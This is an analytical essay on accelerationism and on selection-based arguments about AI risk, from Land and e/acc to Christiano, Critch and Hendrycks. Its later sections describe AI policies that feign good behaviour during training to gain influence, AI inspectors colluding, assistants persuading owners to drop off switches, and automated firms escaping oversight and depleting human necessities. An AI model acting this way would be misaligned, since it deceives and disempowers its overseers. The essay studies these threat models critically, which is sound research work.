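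Land calls the loop intelligent because markets process information. When copper runs short, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Prices also depend on guesses about the future. Investors may give a company billions for machines it hasn't built yet, and the prospect of those machines then determines what engineers work on today. "Machinic Desire" (1993), an essay reprinted in Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011), famously describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. The most sober reading of that line is that expectations about future machines shape what people do now.

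The premise is reasonable if "intelligence" means only the ability to solve problems that no individual could, because markets do that. But a market that rations copper has no beliefs or plans, and people have less reason to defer to it than to a wise adviser. Land can show that capitalism is already intelligent only in this loose sense, and he would need a much richer one to persuade anybody that its growth matters more than human life.

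Land borrowed a theory about the origin of life to support the claim about competition. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals varied and underwent selection before DNA existed. In his theory, the first DNA formed with the help of the clay, took over more and more of the copying, and eventually replaced the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought something similar was now happening to human beings, and Land agreed. In *Meltdown* he calls man "a problem, drag" that capital has to overcome. He also writes that "intelligent infections tend their hosts", which suggests that capital might look after people for as long as it needs them.

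According to "Teleoplexy", markets select through productivity, competitiveness and the value of assets. These measures reward profit, so smarter machinery spreads only where it is more profitable. Suppose a million dollars invested in research earns 8% a year, while a million spent on lobbying for monopolies earns 12%. If the owners reinvest everything, after twenty years the research money has grown to $4.7 million and the lobbying money to $9.6 million, so competition has selected for lobbying. Similarly, bacteria have flourished for billions of years without brains. Land's premise is most plausible where customers pay for intelligence directly, as they do with AI models.

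Land found it "quite conceivable" that large corporations or states would shape the process so heavily that it never reached its end, perhaps in the name of friendly AI or a singleton. He disliked the idea of a singleton because it could stop competition from deciding the future, which was why Bostrom had recommended one.

### Whether any goal outranks intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal. Land attacked the thesis in a blog post, "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land claims that the drives Omohundro had described, such as self-preservation and gathering resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Parental love, for example, presumably spread because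 it kept children alive, but parents now love their children for their own sake.

Even if Land is right about this history, it has produced creatures that value children, music and mathematics for themselves, so it is a poor reason to think that only survival and resources can be real purposes. Pollack replies that if some purpose exists beyond nature, Land cannot know that it is the growth of intelligence, and if none exists, people may choose whatever goals they like. Pollack chooses human goals and writes that he is "with the monkeys".

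Land made another argument, about trust, in a post called "Will-to-Think". Yudkowsky and colleagues had said that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Land imagined a different pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land argued that refusing this pill would place some fixed value above thought, and that anyone who gave reasons for refusing was already relying on thought.

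But a person can use reason to make decisions without wanting as much intelligence as possible. A mother might think carefully and decline an operation that would double her intelligence but might leave her indifferent to her children. She would be using her reason to protect something else she cares about.

Land's defenders can argue that selection favours an AI whose only goal is more intelligence. Such an AI has no other goal to maintain, whereas an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. In a long race, even a small disadvantage could matter, as it did for Bostrom's hobbyists. However, the paperclip AI has good reason to put off making paperclips until it has won. Until then it would behave almost exactly like its rival, and selection cannot favour one of two AIs that behave alike, as Yudkowsky had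 pointed out to Hanson in 2008. Competition might force every AI to act as if intelligence came first without determining what the winner would do afterwards.

### Alexander's polluted lake

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, accepted much of Land's description of competition but drew the opposite conclusion. Moloch is an ancient god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children. Alexander used the name for competition in which each competitor gives up something valuable for an advantage that disappears once the others do the same.

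One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 identical fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farmer runs one, each earns $700 a month.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
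|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | n/a |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 1,000 | n/a | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and does $1 of damage to his own farm, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other farmers lose $999 between them. Once 300 have switched off, each polluter earns $700, the same as when everyone ran a filter, and each further polluter lowers that by another $1.

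So far this example involves only incentives, since the farmers could ruin the lake without anyone going bankrupt or leaving successors. Selection comes in if some farmers keep their filters running on principle. Once 700 others have stopped filtering, the principled farmers earn nothing, while each polluter still makes $300 a month and can save up to buy them out. The lake then becomes polluted even though the principled farmers never changed their minds.

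Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replied that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and suggested that lowering this to 95% would be enough to change the outlook. It would not be enough in the lake example if a 95% selfish farmer counts each dollar that others lose as five cents of his own. He would gain $299 by turning off his filter and count the others' losses as only about $50. To keep his filter on, he would have to count each dollar they lose as about 30 cents.

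A fine works better than kindness here. If the fine for polluting is $300 a month, a farmer who switches off his filter loses a dollar. Even completely selfish farmers would vote for such a fine, because it leaves them with $700 instead of nothing. The problem is harder when no authority covers the whole lake.

Alexander was mainly worried about those cases. He considered an authoritarian state that suppressed competition inside its borders, and concluded that less restrained foreigners would probably outcompete it. Bostrom's tax on non-hobbyists has the same weakness. Land and writers close to him spoke of "Gnon", short for "Nature or Nature's God", and held that societies which defy it fail. Alexander wanted to defeat Gnon. He hoped for a "Gardener", an agent devoted to human values and powerful enough to keep competition within limits. A Gardener would be a singleton, so it would carry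 the risks that Bostrom had listed.

### The founding of effective accelerationism

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Several readers asked what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Adams and Hoffman (2024) introduce him in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* as a physicist who had worked on quantum computing and founded Extropic, an AI start-up. In a 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that e/acc's founders met in online audio chats and bonded by mocking people working on AI safety and effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can, many of whom worry about AI). He also said that physics had helped him out of the nihilism he felt because the universe will eventually run down.

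Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, sets out the movement's theory. It begins with the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside energy source can, under some conditions, rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Beff infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. He treats life, intelligence, companies and capitalism as successively better ways of doing this, and recommends following the "will of the universe".

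In the notes, Beff then argues for markets. He says regulators use simple models of a complicated world and receive distorted information, so he expects competition among many approaches to find better uses for a new technology. Like Land, he regards capitalism as a form of intelligence, and he credits Land in a footnote.

Beff also has "no particular allegiance" to biological life and calls himself a post-humanist. He thinks consciousness has to move to other materials to spread to the stars, and he wants people to work on this directly. Not everyone who uses the e/acc label agrees. In *What is up with e/acc*, an online discussion, one participant said that most members simply like new technology and would oppose banning AI just as they would oppose banning penicillin. Another replied that many members openly regard AI as humanity's successor.

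### What the physics supports

The word "exponentially" has a basis in a standard result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. In simplified form, it reads:

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as the same events happening backwards. For anything visible to the naked eye, σ is so large that the reverse never happens, which is why the ash and smoke from a burnt log do not turn back into a log.

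Crooks's formula compares a process with its own reversal. It can't be used to calculate the odds that someone burns the log rather than making a violin out of it, because those are two different forward processes. England's idea goes further, but it applies only "under some conditions," which is much weaker than a general preference for larger economies.

Even if the universe did have such a preference, every possible AI policy, including a complete ban, would still obey the laws of thermodynamics. If no policy could resist the tendency, accelerationists would not need to help it along. If policy can speed it up or slow it down, people have to decide which they want, and physics can't tell them which to choose.

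Even someone who wanted as much entropy as possible would have reason to be careful. A bomb releases the energy in a lump of uranium faster than a power station does, but it may kill the people who would have built more power stations. An accelerationist can fairly answer that he cares about the total over the whole future, but then survival matters much more than speed. If civilisation could last a billion years at a roughly steady rate of energy use, a ten-year delay would reduce the total by one part in a hundred million. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than that.

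The argument for markets is better, because it rests on a theorem. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness, since the covariance of anything with itself is its variance. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 20% in a year and the other half not at all, so that average growth is 10%. The faster half then has a larger share of the business, and average growth rises to 10.9% the next year. If instead half grow by 30% and half shrink by 10%, the spread is twice as large and the average rises four times as much, from 10% to 13.6%.

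The theorem is about fitness and holds only while the environment stays the same. In Alexander's lake, all the farms with filters earn the same amount, so there is no variance and no selection. The first farmer to switch off his filter introduces the variance that Beff recommends, and profits then fall from $700 to nothing because the farms change the water they all depend on. Whether more variety helps depends on whether competitors can profit by harming one another, and accelerationists would need to show that AI companies cannot profit this way.

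### Andreessen, Buterin and the movement since 2023

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took part in that 2023 conversation, and in October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* connects the manifesto with Land and e/acc, and quotes Andreessen's wish to keep the "techno-capital upward spiral" going forever. But Andreessen defended technology because he expected it to serve people, and he did not ask them to make way for machines, so rejecting Land's view of human beings does not answer the manifesto.

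Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen a month later by proposing what he called "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for defence. He wanted to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines and secure software, and he treated superintelligent AI as a special danger. If his proposal worked, it would give defenders the kind of advantage that Assadi described.

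The recent activities of people close to e/acc are more conventional than its philosophy. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a US political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. That October, Extropic announced chips that use random noise in their circuits to run AI programs. A person could support both without caring about thermodynamic destiny. Land has also gained readers. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona calls his ideas "increasingly consequential" because Land has long held that capitalism is AI.

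### From "this will spread" to "this is good"

A reader of Beff's notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's treatable cancer. He tells her the will of the universe is for her body to feed younger living things, and spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. His science may be correct, but it gives her no reason to die, just as a correct forecast of which machines will multiply gives nobody a reason to welcome them.

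According to a contributor to the online discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, when critics raise this objection, some accelerationists stop defending the outcome as good and say instead that fighting the universe is pointless because the universe will win. This is a critic's account, but it fits Beff's phrase about the will of the universe.

If machines were certain to replace people, trying to prevent it would be wasted effort, but that would give nobody a reason to approve of it or hurry it along. Everyone dies, and doctors still do useful work by delaying death and making it less painful. Even if machines will one day replace people, it matters a great deal whether this takes ten years or ten million, and what the machines are like.

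Land's argument about time is more interesting. In an introduction to accelerationism that Obsolete Capitalism (2017) republished, he warned that people assume they will always have time to think because they have had it so far. If AI changes faster than governments can agree on anything, no one may be able to choose. But this is also a reason to prepare early or slow the change down. Bostrom drew that lesson when he argued for acting before an evolutionary race began.

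Predictions of inevitability can also help bring about what they predict. Land himself wrote in another essay in *Fanged Noumena* that anticipating a trend accelerates it. If investors put money into AI because they believe nothing can stop it, part of its apparent inevitability comes from their belief.

One of the accelerationists' better answers is their warning about central control, which Bostrom shared. It counts strongly against Alexander's Gardener but much less against narrow rules, because a regulator can check that a fish farm has filters without knowing how to run the farm.

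Beff also observes that if every ancestral species had feared its successors, humans would never have existed. This is true, but it has the same bias that Bostrom found in the belief that evolution makes progress. The outcome looks good to humans because it produced them, but their ape ancestors had no reason of their own to welcome it.

Beff's most serious answer is that caring only about humans is parochial, like believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. If machines could have richer lives than people do, a future full of them might be very good. But its value would come from those lives, and the machines' success at multiplying would not be evidence that they had them. Beff accepts that consciousness matters. A commenter who defends him in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says that Beff would value a world less if it had less consciousness. Beff assumes that conscious machines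 would outcompete unconscious ones, because he thinks consciousness appears in any intelligence beyond a certain scale. Bostrom feared that the unconscious ones would win, and neither of them had evidence about minds that nobody has built. If Beff is wrong, following his advice to speed up the competition could lead to a future with no value.

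## Failure without a single responsible machine, from Christiano to Critch

AI safety researchers had returned to writing about competition among machines roughly three years before effective accelerationism had a name. In 2014, Christiano had doubted that a single project could outcompete the rest of the world. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described how people might lose control even if no project did, as firms and governments handed more and more decisions to AI. He set out the two problems he thought would matter most if researchers failed at "intent alignment", which means getting an AI to try to do what its user wants, and said that neither problem was new.

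### What people measure and what training keeps

Trial and error can improve anything that people can measure quickly. A police force can try hundreds of ways of lowering the number of reported crimes and keep the ones that work, but it can't do this for how safe the city will be in thirty years. Making victims afraid to complain would also lower the number of reports, and a capable AI system would find many other ways like this. Christiano expected companies to raise profits in a similar way, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

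People would notice some of this and choose better measures. But as the systems grew too complicated for anyone to understand, people would have to find even the repairs by trial and error and judge them by some other simple measure. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

This is not yet a selection argument, because one police force with one AI system could go wrong in this way even without rivals or copies. Christiano introduces selection only when he considers states that try to slow down, which he expects to fall behind economically and militarily.

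His other problem is a selection argument in which the population consists of "cognitive policies", roughly ways of deciding what to do. Training tries out huge numbers of these policies and keeps the ones that score well. Some may seek influence, and those that also understand their situation will score well, because developers give more influence to systems that score well.

Suppose training turns up 1,000 policies. Of these, 900 perform badly, 20 do what the developers intended, and 80 seek influence and behave well to get it. The developers keep the 100 that score well, and four-fifths of those seek influence. Since all 100 behaved alike, the influence-seekers are in the majority only because there were more of them to start with.

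The argument therefore depends on how common influence-seekers are among capable policies, and Christiano said he didn't know. He feared they might be common because many goals give a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

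Lewontin's conditions fit training only loosely, because developers usually adjust one network step by step and the "variants" are mostly small changes that training could make to it. The conditions fit better after release, when firms copy the systems that perform well and drop the others. Christiano thought the danger was the same in both settings. Shulman said more simply in the comments that systems which try to increase their power and numbers tend to do so, and that selection will favour them unless people weed them out.

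Systems that seek influence could be difficult to weed out. If developers give more authority to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain authority. An inspector has to know something that the system doesn't, so once AI systems are cleverer than people, the inspectors will have to be AI systems too. Christiano feared that some of these inspectors would also seek influence.

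Christiano imagined that influence-seekers would behave well until a war or a cyberattack gave them a chance to gain more by misbehaving. Many automated systems might then fail at once. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would police one another. He compared them to the world's leaders, who could in principle all launch coups at once but don't. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo thought a joint takeover would be hard for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

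### Risk from structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published a month before Christiano's essay, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) questioned the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as a faulty program or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to look further back, at the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely, and called this a structural perspective.

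One of their examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit.

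Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off. They also mention the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the First World War, but the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

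Structural risk is a broader idea than selection. Europe's railways did not reproduce, and Uber's engineers responded to pressure without any company having to disappear. As with Alexander's fish farms, selection occurs only if those who resist the pressure lose out to those who give in.

The word "structural" also has a drawback. As Rohin Shah pointed out in a discussion of Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, it can suggest that nobody in particular was in the wrong. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Uber can be blamed too, because its engineers chose to turn off the brake, even though the pressure on them was real.

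### From one user and one AI to many of each

Critch and the computer scientist David Krueger brought similar concerns into technical research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) set out 29 research directions, arranged by the number of people delegating tasks and the number of AI systems receiving them. Critch and Krueger observed that most technical work on AI safety had concerned one person and one system, and they doubted that this simple case would last.

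If a laboratory learns how to make one powerful system do exactly what one person wants, it has a reason to sell copies, and other laboratories have a reason to build their own. Outsiders will demand a say in how people use the system, and its creators may disagree among themselves. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. It implies that success with a single AI would soon create a population of them, which a selection argument requires.

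Systems that each work well alone can still do damage together. Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing traders using automated trading programs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has a separate section on failures in how AI agents interact.

Critch and Krueger also did not assume that the danger must come from a superintelligent machine. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop the change even if they all agreed to. Such a technology need not be smarter than people in general, just as a virus can destroy a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

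An economy could be prepotent even if no single machine in it were. Critch and Krueger imagine AI-run corporations outcompeting human-run ones, first in finance or manufacturing and later in mining, oil and forestry. Once these corporations can supply one another with everything they need, people have nothing to trade with them and so no influence over what they do. No single person or company would have decided to create this economy, so perhaps no one would be responsible for making it safe.

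Critch and Krueger argue that people would die because they need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore kill people unless someone took care to prevent it. They compare the result to a planet generated at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison is too pessimistic for an economy that grows out of the present one, which already has farms, water companies and environmental laws. Critch and Krueger do say that the risk depends on how much effort people make to reduce it, and they decline to estimate it.

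They also give a short selection argument about testing. If developers hold back every system that looks dangerous, each system they release will either be safe or have dangerous abilities that don't show. This can happen even if no system intends to deceive anyone.

### The production web

Critch gave the general idea a name in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). An agent-agnostic process is a social process whose outcome stays the same when the agents carrying it out are replaced. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will hurry to rejoin the others. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

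Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explained that such processes are easier to understand through roles, such as producer and consumer, than through the firms that fill them. Critch tests a story by changing who does what and in what order, then checking whether the outcome stays the same. He applies this test to the "production web", his story about automated companies.

The story begins when researchers publish a way of combining language with planning. Technology companies build it into software that advises managers, and managers soon find that the software can run their staff for them. Companies that refuse to buy it make decisions more slowly and begin to lose business, so nearly every industry adopts it.

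Companies with little human management then find it quickest to deal with one another. Those in construction, materials, property and utilities form a network with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One member develops software that can do engineering work, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced almost all the workers, who receive generous pensions. A company could keep its staff, but its products would cost more and arrive later.

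Next, the companies switch from banks run by people to digital currencies, because waiting for the banks wastes time. Regulators can no longer trace the money. A company that stayed with its old bank would be easier to inspect but slower to close a deal. Customers have little reason to complain, since goods are plentiful and very cheap. This also makes it hard to bring a case under American competition law, where the main test is whether consumers are worse off.

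By now even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. When everyone realises that the network's aims conflict with human survival, its factories are already well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Christiano made a similar point about delay on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that once AI systems do the work of 100 billion employees, almost everybody doing anything in the world will be an AI that doesn't want the change reversed.

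Critch then gives other versions of the story, all of which end in extinction. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Strict rules have the same weakness as Bostrom's tax on non-hobbyists.

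Critch's stories explain the concept well but are poor evidence for the forecast, because he chose how each one ended. Testing the forecast would require real cases in which some firms refused to automate and others took their place. One reviewer of the post thought Critch had assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that dismisses everyone.

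Selection makes the production web agent-agnostic. If one company is cautious, it shrinks and a less cautious one takes over its role, so the process continues. The story also avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection that firms cannot pass on their character because it depends on senior people. In the production web, the manager is a program that another company can copy exactly.

Other agent-agnostic processes involve no selection. In a second story by Critch, two countries each promise to destroy the other if attacked, and one country's detection system malfunctions. The war that follows kills everyone, whether machines or officers order the retaliation. Neither country has had to multiply or outgrow a rival. Critch notes that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call the mutual threats a structural risk, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) calls one of its own ideas essentially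 the same as his.

### Why the owners would not keep enough for themselves

Christiano replied to Critch's post by asking why the shareholders would end up dead if each company's AI served them well. He argued that a loyal AI would automate the company, trade with the network, produce as much as its rivals and give the proceeds to the shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, it would try to secure some for them. It would also tell the board where things were heading, since the board would want to know.

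He accepted that competition forces companies to invest, but argued that this doesn't determine what eventually happens to the wealth. People need very little of it. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of her income and another reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human purposes. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about 31% and the second owner is still almost 7,000 times as rich as before, so selection against spending on people would be very slow.

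Critch answered that an AI can be loyal in degrees, and that small shortfalls add up. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, and the losses compounded, practically nothing would be left. He suggested that an automated chief executive would at first meet the board regularly so that the directors could correct it. Once the directors noticed that these meetings slowed the company down, they would tell the AI to go ahead without them, even after it warned them that its decisions would suit them less well. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement, and competition law might forbid one.

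Christiano thought this was an ordinary alignment failure. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent just this kind of AI, one that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants. Critch's story supports him, because the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from early training. Losses also compound only if nobody corrects them, and a loyal AI would have reason to look for its own mistakes.

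But Christiano's calculation measures the cost of feeding and housing people, whereas Critch's example concerns the cost of supervising machines, which could be much higher. Suppose two companies start out the same size, and one grows 30% a year while board meetings hold the other to 20%. After twenty years the slower company has about 17% of their combined business. If people can build an AI that they can safely leave unsupervised, no company has to accept this slower growth. If they have to keep checking it, competition will favour companies that check less.

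Critch also argued that a culture devoted to production could spread inside one country without alarming its leaders. Rival countries would copy it to keep up, and its members would cooperate well because they all wanted the same simple thing. Christiano asked for an example and pointed out that an American manufacturer would lose money by giving its best methods to Chinese manufacturers, so competition should eliminate companies that put total production ahead of their own profits. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it, but selfish companies could make that bargain without sharing any values, so the logic of selection still counts against Critch on this point.

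Another commenter also noticed a gap in Christiano's position. A company can raise its share price and still harm its shareholders, such as by poisoning the place where they live. An AI that served the share price perfectly would do the same. Christiano's reassurance applies only if the AI serves all the owners' other interests too. Like Hanson's reassurance about the em economy, it also covers only people with secure property. Christiano agreed that war and insecure property were the most likely ways for competition to do harm.

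Shulman thought governments would step in. A few of them control most of the world's economic and military power, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. He expected honest AI advisers to warn government leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out this century because two or more cultures competed by giving up control over their technology. He put the chance of a single AI taking over the world at about 3%.

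Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He still expected most of the danger to go away if AI systems honestly tried to help their users, a view Christiano largely shared. Critch wanted more researchers to work on how companies and countries could reach and enforce agreements. He argued that companies already had a commercial reason to make AI obey its owners, but much less reason to work on bargains with their rivals. Christiano answered that in Critch's own story, trillion-dollar companies try and fail to make their systems do what the companies want.

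## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans

In Critch's production web, the competitors were companies, and AI systems spread because companies bought them. In March 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, treated the AI systems themselves as the evolving population. He wrote for a general audience and relied on evolutionary theory far more openly than Critch or Christiano had.

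### The premises

The argument of Hendrycks has two main parts: natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. In more detail, it runs:

1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ from one another.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate what already works.
3. Some systems will spread more than others because of their traits.
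4. Competition among firms and among armed forces will make this selection strong enough to overcome many safety measures.
5. Selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the things that make animals and people altruistic will not protect people from AI.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to act against human interests.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks expects many AI systems rather than one because an army, a hospital and an advertising agency want different things, and because a varied group of models usually makes better predictions than any single model. He thinks it unlikely that one AI will go from incompetent to all-powerful almost overnight. If he is wrong, the argument fails at its first premise.

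Hendrycks says that any similarity between one version of an AI and the next is enough for inheritance. This much similarity allows some evolution, but, as Yudkowsky argued in 2007, copying must be much more faithful for complex traits to evolve.

Hendrycks also claims that once Lewontin's conditions are met, evolution is certain and only its intensity is in doubt, so AI risk becomes a question of degree. This inference is hasty because the conditions guarantee that a population will change but do not determine the direction. They would also hold in a market where the most considerate assistants sold best. The argument therefore depends on the claims about strong competition and selfish traits.

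### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. An AI can be selfish in this sense without feelings or intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A lion with a gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer cubs of his own, so the violence can spread even if lions feel no malice and know nothing about genetics.

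"Information" here means whatever a successor inherits, such as genes or a model's code. Hendrycks counts even a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder as a selfish carrier of information, because she protects relatives who carry the same genes. An AI that let its owner delete it so that more copies of the same model could run would be selfish in the same way. Selfishness in this sense need not include self-preservation or a desire for power.

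Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, the mechanical loom was selfish too. Almost anything that spreads by replacing something else qualifies, so it is easy to show that selection favours selfishness, but the result is less alarming.

Hendrycks then draws a stronger conclusion, that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". This claim about motives doesn't follow from his definition of selfishness, which ignores them. Parents sincerely love their children, and that love also spreads the parents' genes. An AI that sincerely cared about its users might likewise spread because users preferred it.

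### How fast and how strong

Hendrycks expects AI evolution to be fast for two reasons. Computer hardware switches at least a million times faster than neurons fire, so an AI might do as much thinking in one second as a human does in eleven days. AI systems could also produce a new generation in minutes, while a human generation takes decades. If a generation took one minute, the 768 generations that Yudkowsky's formula gave for a 3% advantage would pass in under 13 hours.

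Selection can't work faster than differences in success appear. A customer may need months to learn that an assistant gives bad advice, and a program that rewrites itself every minute would go through thousands of versions meanwhile. Only an automatic test could sort them fast enough, and whatever passed the test would spread. Hendrycks expects AI systems to take over this choosing as they begin to design and approve their own successors, but until then selection can go no faster than the market.

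What Hendrycks calls intensity combines speed with how varied the systems are and how hard their owners compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines intensity more exactly, in measurable terms, as how quickly agents adopt their peers' successful behaviour or users and developers replace one system with another. Hendrycks calls high intensity plausible but doesn't estimate it. The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that such an extreme conclusion needed a formal model.

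Hendrycks's historical evidence is that more capable AI methods have repeatedly replaced ones that were easier to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched 200 million moves a second using rules that people had written and could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and nobody could tell from its code why it chose a move. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted.

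Developers' adoption of opaque AI methods is good evidence that competition can spread a property few people want. It is weaker evidence that competition will spread selfishness, since an opaque program can still be harmless and developers chose these methods because they worked.

Hendrycks thinks such choices have little effect. He does not distinguish artificial selection, in which people pick the traits, from natural selection, because a firm that must keep up with its rivals picks whatever keeps it competitive. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich object that people can still direct the process, as breeders do. The disagreement matters more for a trait that buyers would reject if they noticed it than for one that buyers and competition both reward.

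### From drafting emails to running the company

Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, tells a short story about a chief executive who acquires an AI assistant. The assistant begins by drafting emails and suggesting purchases. It does this better than the staff, so the executive gives it control of the inbox and then access to the company's bank accounts.

She checks its work carefully at first. After months without an error she checks less and starts giving it open-ended tasks, such as designing the next product or planning a marketing campaign. Companies that restrict their AI systems fall behind, which persuades her to hand over more. In the end her job is mostly nominal, autonomous AI corporations run the economy, and people realise too late that they have lost control.

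The story so far depends only on incentives, and it could end the same way if every company used the same unchanging assistant. A longer story in the March paper adds selection by making the assistants differ. Some companies tell their assistants never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The assistants with the looser rule have more options and tend to do better, so other companies copy them. Assistants also stay in service longer if they persuade their owners that an off switch makes them less reliable, or if they become part of a power grid. Once AI systems develop the next generation, the original designers' intentions matter less with each generation.

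The claim about looser rules depends on law enforcement. Suppose stealing a trade secret is worth $1 million and carries a 5% chance of a $10 million fine. The thief gains $500,000 on average. If the chance of being caught rises to 10%, the average gain is zero. Above 10%, an AI assistant that steals only when the expected gain is positive will leave the secret alone, just like one that never steals, so selection can't favour either over the other.

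Strict enforcement therefore removes the advantage of the looser rule but doesn't give the honest assistant an advantage. The honest assistant does better only if the other one misjudges the risk, or if customers can tell the two apart and prefer the one that won't steal. A bank, for example, would presumably pay extra for the honest one. Hendrycks's conclusion is most likely to hold for crimes that are lucrative and hard to detect, and his examples are of this kind.

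### Whether a useful assistant is a selfish one

Suppose a bookkeeping assistant spreads to 10,000 firms because it makes very few mistakes. Rival programs lose sales and some bookkeepers lose their jobs, so it is selfish by Hendrycks's definition. But its owners got what they paid for, and nothing in the reason for its success would make it resist correction or deceive anybody. To become a threat, it needs some further trait that increases sales and also does harm. Several are possible:

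| Trait | Why it spreads | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate accounts | Clients save money | Rival sellers and some bookkeepers |
| Tax fraud that auditors miss | Clients save more money | Other taxpayers |
| Confident guesses | Clients think it knows more than it does | The client, later |
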